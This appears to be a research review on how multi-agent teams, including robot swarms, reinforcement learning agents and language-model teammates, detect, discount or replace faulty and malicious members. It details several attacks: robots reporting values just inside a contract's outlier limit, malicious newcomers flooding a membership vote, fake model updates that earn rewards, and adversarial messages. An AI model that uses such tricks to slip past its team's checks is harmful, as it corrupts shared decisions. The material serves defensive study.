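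Teammates may also remain wary of an agent after it starts working properly again. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) had language models play a game in which they could pay to check a teammate's work. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game when its teammate was always right. When the teammate failed in the first game only, Opus averaged 2.1 checks per game over the ten correct games that followed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.6 and 2.8, and the higher one was about the same as its rate with a stranger.

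The timing of failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the two failures came four games apart. The experiment used simple arithmetic puzzles, with only ten runs for each pattern of failures and five with a teammate that was always right. If the result holds more widely, an honest agent that fails several times during one outage could face more suspicion than an attacker that spaces out its offences.

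## Robot swarms that decide their own membership

Both Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues relied on an authority to review accusations after the event. A robot swarm, a large group of simple robots that coordinate by exchanging messages with whichever robots are nearby, usually has no such authority. Its designers often want it to work where outside help can't reach. A research group in Brussels has built swarms that keep their own records of which robot reported what and, more recently, swarms that vote on which robots may stay.

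The group's usual test task is deliberately simple. Small wheeled robots wander over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on the share that is white (25%). Each robot reads the colour beneath it once a second, and its estimate is the share of its readings that were white. A single robot could do this alone, but nobody would know if it were faulty.

The robots record their estimates on a blockchain, a ledger of which every robot keeps a copy. New entries arrive in blocks, and each block contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry invalidates every later block. The ledger also holds a smart contract, a program that every robot runs on the same entries, so they all get the same result. Robots pass blocks to each other only within a range of about ten centimetres.

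### Paying to report

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a scheme in which a robot must stake 40 tokens each time it reports an estimate. Once a smart contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it discards any that lie too far from the current swarm estimate and averages the rest to get the new one. Robots with accepted estimates get their stakes back and split the other robots' stakes equally. If 16 robots report and the contract discards three estimates, the other 13 robots each get back their 40 tokens plus about 9.2 more (120/13).

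Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Because the gaps between payments keep doubling, all robots can afford to report at the start, but later they can keep reporting only if their estimates are accepted. A robot that persistently sends false estimates, such as always reporting 0%, soon runs out of tokens and almost stops reporting, without any other robot having to accuse it. In a ten-hour simulation where six of 24 robots always reported 0%, each of the six sent about five estimates in the first hour, one in the second and almost none after that.

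Strobel and colleagues tested it with up to 24 physical robots. When nine of the 24 always reported 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average would have been about 15.6%, an error of more than nine points. The swarm took longer to settle on an answer because it received fewer usable estimates.

The scheme can also penalise honest robots. In one simulated run, two honest robots reported early, after only a few readings, and the contract rejected their estimates. As a result, they earned far fewer tokens than the others and had fewer to spend on later reports.

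### Lying just inside the limit

The contract's code is on the ledger, so a malicious robot can look up exactly how far its report may differ from the swarm's mean. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) simulates robots that exploit this. It takes the limit to be 10 percentage points and has each "smart" malicious robot report the mean minus nine points, plus a little random noise so that the reports are not identical.

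Strobel and colleagues give the limit as 20 points, but 10 seems to fit their results better. If a quarter of the robots report 0% and the rest about 25%, the first average is roughly 19%, so a 20-point limit would not exclude the 0% reports.

To see how the trick works, suppose eight robots each report once per round, the limit is 10 points, and honest robots always report 25%. The table gives the swarm's estimate after each round, starting from 25%.

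| Round | 2 of 8 malicious | 4 of 8 malicious | 5 of 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 17.1% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 16.6% | 4.7% |

With two malicious robots, the honest reports keep the estimate at about 22%. With four, it falls towards 16%. With five, the estimate is more than 10 points below the true value after the third round, so the contract rejects the honest reports as outliers and gives their stakes to the malicious robots. Nothing then stops the estimate from falling to zero. In this simplified case, the honest robots lose control of the estimate once the malicious share passes about 53%. In practice, honest robots' estimates vary, so the contract would reject some of them earlier.

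Strobel and colleagues had foreseen reports that are "almost" outliers, and expected an honest majority to limit the damage. The calculation supports this expectation as long as nobody can change the majority. Their swarms had fixed membership, but in an open swarm, where robots may join during the task, an attacker can keep adding malicious ones. When Zakir and colleagues added one malicious robot every two minutes to a swarm of eight honest ones, the old method still worked against robots that always reported 0%, but smart malicious robots pushed the estimate towards zero. The method also failed when half the original robots were malicious and every newcomer was honest, because the swarm had already settled on a low estimate and the newcomers' correct reports looked like outliers.

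### A vote on who stays

There are good reasons to let robots join. In an arena about four times the usual size, 12 honest robots struggled to estimate the share of white tiles, and adding more until there were 30 brought the error close to zero. Zakir and colleagues therefore wanted a swarm that could grow and still remove intruders. They borrowed the idea of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting through smart contracts. A removal works as follows:

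1. About every eight minutes, each robot with voting rights examines the others' recent estimates. If it suspects any robot, it asks the contract for a vote.
2. The contract calls a vote once half the swarm, and at least five robots, have asked for one.
3. Each voter submits its own list of suspects. The contract collects lists until the robots have added five more blocks, which takes at least 75 seconds.
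4. The contract removes every robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes against it. The remaining robots ignore it from then on, and those that voted against it share its tokens.

The ledger counts the votes, so the robots do not need the secret shares that Chan and colleagues loaded onto sensor nodes in advance, and the swarm can give voting rights to a robot nobody had planned for. However, the payment in the last step rewards a successful false accusation as much as a true one.

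In the simulations, an honest robot first checks whether three or more robots have nearly identical estimates, which it treats as collusion. If it finds none, it lists the robots whose estimates differ from the mean by more than a threshold, which rises with the spread of all the estimates. Malicious robots list the honest robots whose estimates are closest to the mean.

### Probation for newcomers

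The original robots can vote from the start, but a newcomer must first contribute a set number of valid estimates, which Zakir and colleagues call alpha. They compared alpha values of 1 and 10.

Suppose 12 honest founders expel six malicious newcomers, and two more malicious robots join for each one expelled. If alpha is 1, the 12 new arrivals need to report only one estimate before they can vote. They then supply 12 of the 24 lists, exactly the half they need to expel any honest robot they agree on. If alpha is 10, they must report nine more estimates before they can vote, and the founders, who hold all the votes until then, can expel them first.

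Probation gives the swarm time to detect malicious robots, but it does not prove that a robot is honest. A smart malicious robot can supply ten plausible estimates and get the vote if it is not expelled first. Zakir and colleagues argue that a DAO can deal with robots that behave well for a long time and then turn malicious, because it can weigh a robot's full history. They have not shown this, because the detector in their simulations looked only at recent rounds. Probation also does not restrain malicious founders, because they never have to serve it.

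### Three simulated attacks

Zakir and colleagues tested the vote in three situations. Every simulation began with 12 robots and lasted an hour, and each result comes from ten runs. The white tiles were clustered, so honest robots that had wandered over different areas could disagree widely. "Naive" malicious robots always reported 0%, and smart ones used the nine-point trick.

| | Liars already inside | Attempted takeover | Mixed growth |
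|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious robots at the start | 4 of 12 | none | none |
| Robots added for each removal | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a newcomer is malicious | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Further newcomers on a schedule | none | after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes | after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes |

When the swarm already contained naive liars, the two settings removed similar shares of them. But with an alpha of 1, the swarm also expelled more honest robots, and its estimates were less accurate and less consistent. Smart liars were harder to identify, and wrongful removals rose under both settings. An alpha of 10 still led to many more correct removals. The share of liars stayed at around a third, and the error stayed within five percentage points with either setting, probably because smart liars shift the estimate only slightly.

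The attempted takeover produced the largest difference. Each expulsion let in two more malicious robots, so even a perfectly accurate vote temporarily increased the malicious share. That share peaked at up to 80% with an alpha of 10 and 100% with an alpha of 1. With an alpha of 10, the swarm could recover because most of the intruders could not yet vote, and both the malicious share and the error later fell. Both stayed high with an alpha of 1. However, the malicious share fell below 33% during the last 15 minutes of the runs, when the researchers admitted no new malicious robots. The result therefore shows recovery after an attack has stopped, which is easier than withstanding one that continues.

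In mixed growth, the swarm nearly tripled in size before shrinking again. With an alpha of 10, it ended at almost twice its original size, with a low error and almost no smart malicious robots left. With an alpha of 1, more of the smart malicious robots remained. Even an alpha of 10 led to more wrongful removals than when the malicious robots were already in the swarm. Zakir and colleagues partly attribute this to their test for collusion. As honest robots gather more readings, their estimates converge on the true value, so they start to look as if they are colluding.

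An alpha of 10 was therefore better overall, but the researchers tested only these two values. A much longer probation would leave the founders in control longer, and would be a poor choice if many of them were malicious or had broken down.

They also repeated the takeover test with eight physical robots in an arena of one square metre. They shortened the interval between checks to two and a half minutes and stopped adding robots once 24 were active. The number of robots fell in roughly the same way as in matching simulations. The test shows that the vote can run on real hardware, but only one run for each combination of alpha and attacker type gives little evidence of how often the robots would make mistakes.

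### How wrongful removals stop the ledger

In the takeover test, swarms with an alpha of 1 removed fewer robots than those with an alpha of 10 because they had expelled so many honest founders that the ledger could stop working.

Only the founders may add blocks. Strobel and colleagues describe a rule under which each of the *N* robots with this right may sign only one block in any run of ⌊*N*/2⌋ + 1. The rule is meant to ensure that a majority agrees on the ledger's contents. With 12 founders, each may sign one block in any run of seven, so the ledger needs at least seven working founders. If the swarm expels six founders and the list of authorised robots stays the same, the other six can sign one block each, but none of them may sign the seventh.

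The contract then receives no estimates or votes, so the swarm can't update its answer or expel any more robots, including the malicious ones that caused the problem. A swarm that wrongly excludes robots therefore loses their work and can also lose its ability to make decisions.

The protocol lets authorised robots authorise others by majority vote. The swarm could replace lost founders by promoting newcomers in time, but this would also give possible intruders control over the ledger. Malicious robots that made up more than half of the authorised group could decide what the ledger recorded.

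### Public rules and private suspicions

With the token scheme, any robot can check why the contract rejected a report, but an attacker can use the same information to learn how to avoid rejection. Under the membership vote, the procedure is public, but each robot can keep its reasons for suspicion private. Zakir and colleagues argue that attackers will find it harder to evade rules they cannot see.

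Their experiments provide little evidence for this. All the honest robots used the same detector, and the malicious ones did not try to work out what it was. The nine-point trick targeted the old threshold. An attacker could probably learn something about the new rules by watching which robots are expelled, since the ledger records every removal.

Secrecy also makes the vote harder to review. The ledger records which robots voted to expel a member but not their reasons, so an honest robot expelled by mistake cannot point to the error, and a malicious voter does not have to justify its list.

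Another option is to keep the rule public but hide the estimates at first. Strobel and colleagues suggest that each robot publish a fingerprint of its estimate, which prevents it from changing the estimate later, and reveal the number only after enough others have published their fingerprints. This would stop a robot from copying reports in the current round, but probably not the nine-point trick, which requires only the swarm's mean from the previous round. To hide the mean as well, the swarm would have to calculate with encrypted numbers, which Strobel and colleagues also mention as a possibility.

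### Earning tokens by looking normal

Stakes and rewards work only if the contract can identify useful work, which is harder when the robots share something more complicated than a percentage. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology*, Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues (2024) simulated 15 robots that learned to predict one another's movements. In federated learning, each robot trains a model on its own data and shares the model but not the data. The contract combined the models each time seven robots had submitted theirs.

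Each robot began with 21 tokens and staked five on each model it submitted, so it had enough to lose four full stakes. The contract rejected any model too far from the shared one. It then ranked the rest by how typical their distance from the shared model was, rewarded the five most typical and penalised the other two. Rewards and penalties were larger for robots that claimed to have used more data.

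This worked well against faulty robots that submitted random numbers, but not against smart malicious robots, which did no training. They took the current shared model, measured how much it had changed in the last round, and added random changes of about that size. The contract ranked these imitations highly because they looked like typical updates. The smart robots consistently earned more tokens than the honest ones, especially when they made up three or more of the 15 robots.

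At first, this did modest harm, mainly by slowing the learning. The greater danger is that such robots could collect most of the tokens and then start submitting harmful models together. Pacheco and colleagues included rewards so that robots could recover from temporary faults, and left this weakness to future work. A probation based on the same ranking would have the same flaw, since the imitators would pass it at least as easily as honest newcomers.

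### Losing influence instead of membership

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps suspected robots in the team but reduces their influence. The researchers thought it unwise to block flagged robots because detectors make mistakes. They had 12 robots with cheap cameras agree on the colour of a landmark marked as valuable. The robots could belong to different owners, some of whom might want a false answer.

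A robot's tokens serve as its reputation. It deposits a fixed share of them with each vote, so a robot with more tokens has more influence on the result. The contract settles the vote once the deposits exceed two thirds of what they would be if every robot had voted. Robots on the losing side forfeit their deposits to the majority, which also receives newly created tokens.

Suppose each of the 12 robots has 30 tokens and deposits a third of them per vote. Seven robots vote for the correct answer, two vote against it and three abstain. The contract creates 120 new tokens.

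| | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of all tokens before | Share of all tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot in the majority | 30 | 50 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Each robot that abstained | 30 | 30 | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Each robot that voted against | 30 | 20 | 8.3% | 4.2% |

Robots that abstain keep all their tokens but lose influence because the total number of tokens grows. This matters because malicious robots can obstruct a vote by staying silent, and a robot stuck in a corner has the same effect. When the researchers set the number of new tokens to zero, silent attackers lost no influence.

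The two-thirds rule is a compromise. If the contract required more deposits, attackers with less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by abstaining. If it required fewer, they could outvote the honest robots that had already reported.

In 160 runs with physical robots, each with one to four attackers, the swarm never agreed on a wrong answer. In 400 longer simulations, four attackers together started with a third of the tokens, the most the system is designed to withstand. They ended up with more than 60% of the tokens in five of these simulations. An accidental fault in one honest robot can be enough to cause this, because a wrong decision gives the attackers more tokens and makes another wrong decision more likely. Pacheco and colleagues left these five runs out of their averages. In the others, the attackers lost influence, and the average time to reach agreement fell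 from 6 minutes for the first decision to 3.7 minutes for later ones.

Because reports are public, a robot can also gain reputation by copying the most trusted members. The researchers suggest encrypting votes until the contract has enough of them, much as in the fingerprint method.

An attacker with little influence can still do harm. The contract can consider only a few proposals at once (three with the deposits in the example), and a robot with hardly any tokens can fill those places with false proposals because its deposit shrinks along with its reputation. Pacheco and colleagues suggest either barring such robots from voting until someone repairs them, which amounts to exclusion, or requiring a minimum reputation to open a proposal. Under the second option, a robot with few tokens could still vote on other robots' proposals and earn its reputation back.

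## Robot teams that take over a lost member's tasks

All the swarm robots in the experiments above did the same job, so an expelled robot left no particular task undone. In many other teams, each robot has its own area to search or clean, so when one is lost, the others have to decide who will finish its work.

Song and Gupta (2019) describe *CARE* (Cooperative Autonomy for Resilience and Efficiency), a method for robots that jointly cover an unknown area, for example to find mines or clean a factory floor. The robots divide the area into equal regions and share a map of the cells they have searched. They know roughly how many targets, such as mines, to expect in each region, but not where they are.

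### How neighbours decide who takes over

Every robot regularly broadcasts a "heartbeat" message. When a robot fails, the team responds as follows:

1. A neighbour that receives no heartbeat for a set time marks the robot as failed. The team accepts this only if most of the robot's nearest neighbours (three in the main simulations) have noticed the same silence.
2. If another robot is already working in the same area, it takes over. Otherwise, the nearest neighbours decide together while the rest of the team keeps working.
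3. The neighbours consider the abandoned area and their own areas, leaving out any that they will finish within 30 seconds.
4. They estimate how many undiscovered targets each area holds. Each robot also estimates its chance of finishing each area before its battery runs out, given its working time so far, the distance and the work left.
5. In each of 50 rounds, one robot chosen at random considers a switch to another area. It switches if this increases its contribution, meaning the number of targets the group would expect to lose without it.

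In one simulation, robot 7 failed with 16 expected targets left in its area. Its nearest neighbours were robots 2, 6 and 8. The table shows the number of targets in each area multiplied by the robot's chance of finishing that area.

| Robot | Expected targets if it stays | Expected targets if it alone takes over area 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 14.6 |

Robots 2, 6 and 8 would each gain by moving to area 7 if the other two stayed put. But once robot 8 has moved, it has a 91% chance of finishing the area, so robot 2 would add only about 1.3 targets there. Robots 2 and 6 therefore stay where they are, and no robot works in robot 8's old area until another is free.

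The process settles because a switch that raises one robot's contribution raises the group's total by the same amount, which makes this what game theorists call a potential game. The robots can be assigned in only a finite number of ways, so the total cannot keep rising.

The robots may still settle on an arrangement that is not the best. For example, if robot 2 took area 7 and robot 8 took area 2, neither would gain by switching again, although the group's expected total would be 31.0 targets instead of 31.2. The algorithm can accept a worse switch to escape such arrangements, but under the paper's formula and settings, the chance of accepting one that loses even one target is about two in a billion.

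### What the simulations found

Song and Gupta simulated ten robots in a square 50 metres wide with many obstacles and 106 targets. Two robots failed during the search. With CARE, the others covered the whole area and found every target. When the robots did not cooperate, they covered 89% and missed 28 targets.

CARE and two other cooperative methods all achieved full coverage, but CARE was the fastest. It took 17% less time than a method in which robots take over abandoned areas only after finishing their own, and 44% less time than one in which robots have no areas of their own and often cross ground that others have searched.

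Much of the time saving probably came from how CARE redirects robots that have finished their work, since CARE was still 16% faster than the first of these methods in a simulation without failures. Taking over a lost robot's tasks at once mainly helped the team find targets earlier. Each comparison comes from a single scenario, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Smaller teams took longer to search the same area and ended with less reliable batteries. With one failure, the search took 747 seconds with ten robots and 2,259 seconds with four. By the end, the surviving robots' average battery reliability was 90% in the larger team and 9% in the smaller one.

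When the failed robot's area held few targets, its three neighbours chose to stay in their own areas, and two of them moved to cover it only after finishing there. Song and Gupta proved that the team eventually covers everything if at least one robot survives, but they assumed perfect communication.

### When robots have different abilities

CARE's simulated robots could all do the same work. *A Resilient and Energy-Aware Task Allocation Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Notomista, Mayya and colleagues, 2021) covers robots that cannot always replace each other. The framework lists each robot's features, such as wheels or a camera, the abilities those features provide, and the abilities each task needs. Different features can provide the same ability. For example, wheels and propellers can both get a robot to a place. A central computer then looks for an assignment that meets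 every task's needs while using little energy.

Suppose one task is to carry a box and the other is to film a bridge. Each needs one robot.

| Robot | Features | Can carry the box | Can film the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wheels, camera | no | yes |
| B | wheels, gripper | yes | no |
| C | propellers, camera, gripper | yes | yes |

A and B are closer, so A films, B carries and C stays idle. A then drives into mud. The framework gives each robot a score for each task and compares the robot's actual progress with what its motion model predicts. If the robot falls short, its score drops by the shortfall multiplied by a fixed rate. If A loses half a unit of progress per second and the rate is 0.2, its score falls from 1 to 0 in ten seconds. The computer then assigns the filming to C.

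The team can react faster to a fault that a robot detects in itself. If C's camera now breaks, the computer removes the camera from C's list of features and immediately looks for another robot. By the paper's equations, the filming goes back to A, even though A is still stuck, because a low score only counts against an assignment, while a missing feature rules it out.

If A's camera breaks too, nobody can film, and the equations have no solution even though B could still carry the box. Notomista and colleagues assume that the team has enough features for every task and describe no fallback for this case. A designer would have to add one, such as dropping the filming and letting B carry the box.

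The researchers tested the framework with five robots in an 80-second run. One robot had to cross the arena while three escorted it and pointed simulated cameras at a landmark. When an escort lost its camera, it swapped roles with the robot it was escorting, which still had a camera. Later, an escort on wheels got stuck in a simulated low-friction zone. Its score fell to zero, and a robot representing a drone replaced it.

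### Preparing a replacement before it is needed

In *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, Rossano, Lim and How (2025) criticize the 2021 framework for waiting until a score reaches zero, which wastes time in which a replacement could already be on its way. They consider disaster relief missions in which a search robot may meet debris that only a clearing robot can remove. The search robot first looks for another route, and meanwhile the team does not know whether it will need help.

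The AURA method treats the search robot's falling score as a warning. At its simplest setting, a score of 0.6 means a 40% chance that the task will need help. AURA then favours giving the clearing robots jobs near the search robot, so that they keep working but can reach it quickly. If the search robot recovers, its score returns to 1.

Rossano and colleagues report that, in simulations, their method increased expected mission value by up to 18% over methods that wait until the need for help is confirmed. When the team knew the risks in advance, the gain was up to 15% over methods that assign spare robots to uncertain tasks.

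AURA deals with tasks that may need extra help and does not cover robots that may be lying. A team could still borrow the idea and assign a possible replacement to tasks near a suspect while it gathers evidence. If the suspicion proved wrong, the team would lose only a little efficiency.

### Borrowing a lost sensor

A robot that loses a sensor may be able to keep its task by using a teammate's. In *Resilience by Reconfiguration* (Ramachandran, Preiss and Sukhatme, 2019), when a robot loses a resource such as a sensor or processor, a central controller checks whether any robot still has that resource. If one does, the controller rearranges the team's communication links. If none does, it sends the whole team back to base.

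Otherwise, the controller changes a small number of links to give robots better access to the team's resources through their direct neighbours. The new network must still connect every robot. The controller then works out where the robots should fly, since linked robots must stay within radio range of each other.

In a simulation, seven quadrotors (drones with four rotors) each began with three resources. After 19 failures, the team no longer had all three. Calculating a new arrangement took about three seconds on average. Seven real quadrotors flew the same sequence, which a computer had calculated in advance.

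In a separate test on 1,000 random networks, the method usually gave robots better access to resources than adding one random link did. The advantage was clear when robots had 20% or 50% of the possible resources but largely disappeared at 80%, when almost any neighbour could help.

A different kind of sensor may also replace a lost one. *Resilient Monitoring in Heterogeneous Multi-robot Systems through Network Reconfiguration* (Ramachandran, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2020) requires only that each robot can track a target using its own sensors and those of its direct neighbours. A robot that loses its camera might therefore still track the target with a combination of other sensors nearby.

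The 2019 method does not cover the loss of a whole robot, but a team could use it as a mild response to a suspect. If the team distrusts only a robot's camera, it can treat the camera as lost and let the robot use a neighbour's. This is safe only if the rest of the robot can be trusted. The robot also then depends on that neighbour, and without a second source it cannot check whether the borrowed readings are true.

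### When the lost member is still moving

An operator can stop and replace a suspected software agent, but a suspected robot remains in the workspace. It can block a passage, collide with its replacement or keep working on a task the team has given to another robot. CARE lets a robot keep its search area as long as it sends heartbeats, however badly it searches.

A suspected robot can also report work it has not done. If it marks cells as searched without visiting them, CARE counts them as covered, and a replacement will skip them. False reports can also make its area seem less worth taking over. If the team expects 16 targets there and the robot falsely claims to have found 16, the estimate of remaining targets falls to about 1.6. The 2021 framework has a similar weakness if robots measure their own progress, because a lying robot can report that it is on schedule. Other robots would have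 to observe its progress instead.

Song and Gupta, Notomista and colleagues, and Ramachandran and colleagues (2019) ran experiments with silent robots, stuck robots and lost resources, but none with robots that lied. Their experiments therefore do not test any of the following ways of using a suspect, although CARE's numbers give an idea of the drawbacks.

The team could give the suspect less important work. In the example above, robot 8's old area held only about 1.35 expected targets, so a suspect searching there could hide far fewer targets than in an area with 16. This limits the harm from false reports, but not from a robot that rams its teammates.

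The team could also give a suspected member work that is easy to check. Suppose the suspect claims to have cleaned 100 cells of floor but has skipped ten. A teammate that inspects 20 cells at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one dirty cell. If the suspect skipped only one, the chance is 20%. Mine searches are harder to check, because an empty cell looks the same whether or not the suspect searched it. An inspection exposes the suspect only if it finds a mine that the suspect failed to report.

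Duplicating the work protects the team better but uses another robot's time. CARE's formula could help a team decide when this is worthwhile. Suppose robot 7 had not failed and had a 91% chance of finishing if it was searching honestly, but the team saw only a 50% chance that it was. Robot 8 would then add about 7.9 expected targets by searching robot 7's area, compared with 1.3 by searching its own. However, CARE makes robots in the same area search separate parts, so it would need to be changed to let another robot check the suspect's part.

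The team also has to decide whether to trust the work a suspect did before it came under suspicion. Song and Gupta describe an older method, ORMSTC, in which neighbours search a failed robot's entire area again. They list this as a drawback, which is reasonable if the robot simply broke down. If the robot may have lied, the second search is useful because it covers any cells the robot falsely claimed to have searched. At the speed in CARE's simulations, one robot would take about six and a half minutes to repeat half an area. A team that knows when the trouble began could recheck only the later work.

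## Reinforcement learning teams that discount messages or act without them

Engineers wrote the rules that the robots above follow when they take over a lost member's tasks. In reinforcement learning, agents instead try actions and gradually favour those that earn more reward. Each agent learns a policy, which turns what it observes into an action. An agent usually sees only part of its surroundings, so researchers often train a team together and let its members exchange messages, typically lists of numbers. Agents that act on the messages earn more reward, so their policies come to depend on them. If every message in training is honest, the agents never learn when to doubt one. A car trained this way may then drive into a busy junction because one teammate falsely reports that it is empty.

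Researchers published three early defences against false messages between 2021 and 2024. They tried to repair the messages, outvote them or reduce their influence.

### Repairing suspect messages

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained an attacker to find harmful messages. The attacker altered the numbers that one randomly chosen agent sent as messages, while the agent went on acting normally. They tested this in a hunting game where at least two of three predators had to grab a prey at the same moment to catch it. The attacker reduced the team's score by 40% in one version of the game and by 33% in a version that penalised failed attempts.

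The defence is a filter made of two neural networks, which processes messages before the other agents receive them:

1. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious and flags suspicious ones.
2. A reconstructor replaces each flagged message with its estimate of the original.
3. The filter passes on the repaired messages along with the unflagged ones.

The suspected agent therefore stays in the team, and the filter is meant to recover whatever is useful in its messages. Xue and colleagues trained the two networks on examples where they knew the original message and whether an attacker had altered it. They also trained the reconstructor to leave honest messages unchanged, so that wrongly flagging an honest agent would do little harm.

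In the hunting game, the filter brought the score back close to its original level. In a traffic game with one junction, the attack cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. With four junctions, the filter raised the success rate from 88.8% under attack to 93.2%, but results varied too much between runs for that gain to be certain.

The filter worked much less well against an attacker that adapted to it. When the researchers stopped training the filter and retrained the attacker, the hunting team's score fell again, by about 30% and 20% in the two versions. They therefore developed R-MACRL, which trains a series of attackers and filters against each other and defends with a mixture of the filters. Across six tasks with one attacker, the mixture raised the expected score by 2% to 11% compared with a single filter.

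In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) doubt that reconstructing messages is practical. A useful message contains something the receiver does not know, so if an attacker replaces the whole message, the filter may have nothing to recover the original from. The attackers in Xue and colleagues' work added false numbers to the honest message or blended the two, which probably left the filter part of the original to work with.

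### Letting small groups of messages vote

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, designed a defence that does not have to identify false messages. It assumes that honest messages overlap enough to suggest similar actions. The method, called Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), works as follows:

1. During training, an agent sees only a few of its teammates' messages at each step, chosen at random, so it learns to act on small subsets.
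2. In use, it forms every possible subset of that size and works out which action its policy would choose for each one.
3. If it is choosing between separate actions, such as directions, it takes the one with the most votes. If it is choosing a quantity, such as a speed, it takes the median.

A false message can affect only the subsets that contain it. If an agent receives messages from eight teammates, two of them malicious, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of messages contain no malicious message, so clean pairs are the majority. With subsets of three, only 20 of 56 are clean. The table shows how many subsets are clean in other cases.

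| Messages in each subset | Number of subsets | Clean, with 1 malicious sender | Clean, with 2 | Clean, with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

If fewer than half the messages are malicious, most subsets of one message are clean, meaning they contain no malicious messages. Larger subsets give the agent more information to act on, but most of them stay clean only if fewer messages are malicious. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest size at which most subsets are still clean, which is two in this example.

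### What the guarantee covers

When the agent chooses a quantity, a majority of clean subsets is enough to guarantee that the median lies between the lowest and highest values those subsets recommend, whatever the attackers send and however closely they cooperate. If clean subsets recommend speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the agent will drive within that range.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a value inside the range can still be dangerous. Suppose a car must steer around a tree. Eight clean pairs recommend going left, seven recommend going right, and the 13 contaminated pairs recommend going straight. The median recommendation is to go straight, which would make the car hit the tree.

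When actions are discrete, the guarantee requires the winning action to get more votes than there are contaminated subsets. In the example, 13 of the 28 pairs are contaminated, so the action needs at least 14 votes, which ensures that at least one clean pair recommended it. The other 13 votes could all come from contaminated pairs. An agent that knows the maximum number of malicious senders can check this condition at every step by counting votes. If the clean pairs split eight to seven between two actions and the contaminated pairs all vote for a third, the third wins with 13 votes and the guarantee does not apply.

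If the agent meets these conditions at every step, its total reward is at least as high as the worst result its policy could get from randomly chosen clean subsets. The method needs only an honest majority, whereas Lamport and colleagues required more than two thirds of the generals to be loyal. The method solves an easier problem, because each agent only has to choose a reasonable action for itself, without having to agree with the others.

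### Testing the vote

Sun and colleagues tested AME in two main tasks. In one, nine agents each searched for food of their own colour and told teammates about any food they saw in the teammates' colours. In the other, ten distributors shared what their customers had ordered so that each could predict demand. The attacker always targeted one victim, and the strongest attacks came from a network trained to reduce that victim's reward.

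Agents without a defence did far worse under attack, and sometimes worse than an agent that never communicated. Training them against simulated attackers did not help, perhaps because the attackers could change several messages by any amount. When AME used subsets of two messages, one or two malicious senders had little effect on the reward. With three, more than the guarantee covers, AME still did better than the alternatives.

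The number of subsets grows quickly with the size of the team. An agent with 29 teammates would have to evaluate 118,755 subsets of five at every step. It can evaluate a random sample instead, but this makes the guarantee probabilistic. In the food task with two malicious senders, even a single random pair gave much better results than no defence.

Sun and colleagues also suggest removing identified liars before the vote. With 29 senders, three of them malicious, the largest safe subset has five messages. If the agent correctly removes one liar, it can use subsets of eight, which give it more information. But if it removes an honest sender by mistake and still uses subsets of eight, only about 35% of them are free of malicious messages, so the agent would lose its guarantee without knowing it.

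### Scaling each message's influence

Yu and colleagues wanted agents to use what they know when they judge a message. If a teammate reports a target at a place the agent has just searched, the agent has reason to doubt the report. Their method, ADMAC (Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication), gives each message a weight, much as some language-model teams weight each other's written answers:

1. The agent scores each possible action using only its own observations and memory.
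2. It works out a separate set of scores from each message.
3. A reliability estimator compares the message with the agent's observations and memory and gives it a weight between 0 and 1.
4. The agent multiplies each message's scores by its weight, adds them to its own scores, and turns the totals into probabilities of choosing each action.

Suppose an agent's own observations give "left" a score of 1 and "right" a score of 0. An honest message adds 1 to "left", and a false one adds 4 to "right". The table shows how the weights affect the agent's choice.

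| Weight of honest message | Weight of false message | Score for left | Score for right | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% |

To train the estimator, Yu and colleagues labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without any attack. The label therefore depends on the message's effect, so an honest message is labelled unreliable if it misleads the agent, and a false one can still be labelled reliable if it does no harm.

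The researchers tested ADMAC with teams of five agents in three tasks: searching for food, looking for a hidden prey, and collecting treasures whose locations only their teammates knew. The teams faced four kinds of attack that differed from those used in training. ADMAC had the best overall performance, measured by how quickly the team finished. Misjudged messages still slowed the team down, since it would have done better with a hypothetical estimator that made no mistakes.

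Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC works less well when messages contain information that only the sender has. The receiver then has little to compare them with, yet these are the messages an agent most needs from its teammates.

### What an honest team loses

AME has a similar problem even when nobody lies. If only one of an agent's eight teammates has seen the agent's food, that teammate's message appears in just seven of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote them. This happens because the vote protects the agent from a single liar by limiting every sender's influence.

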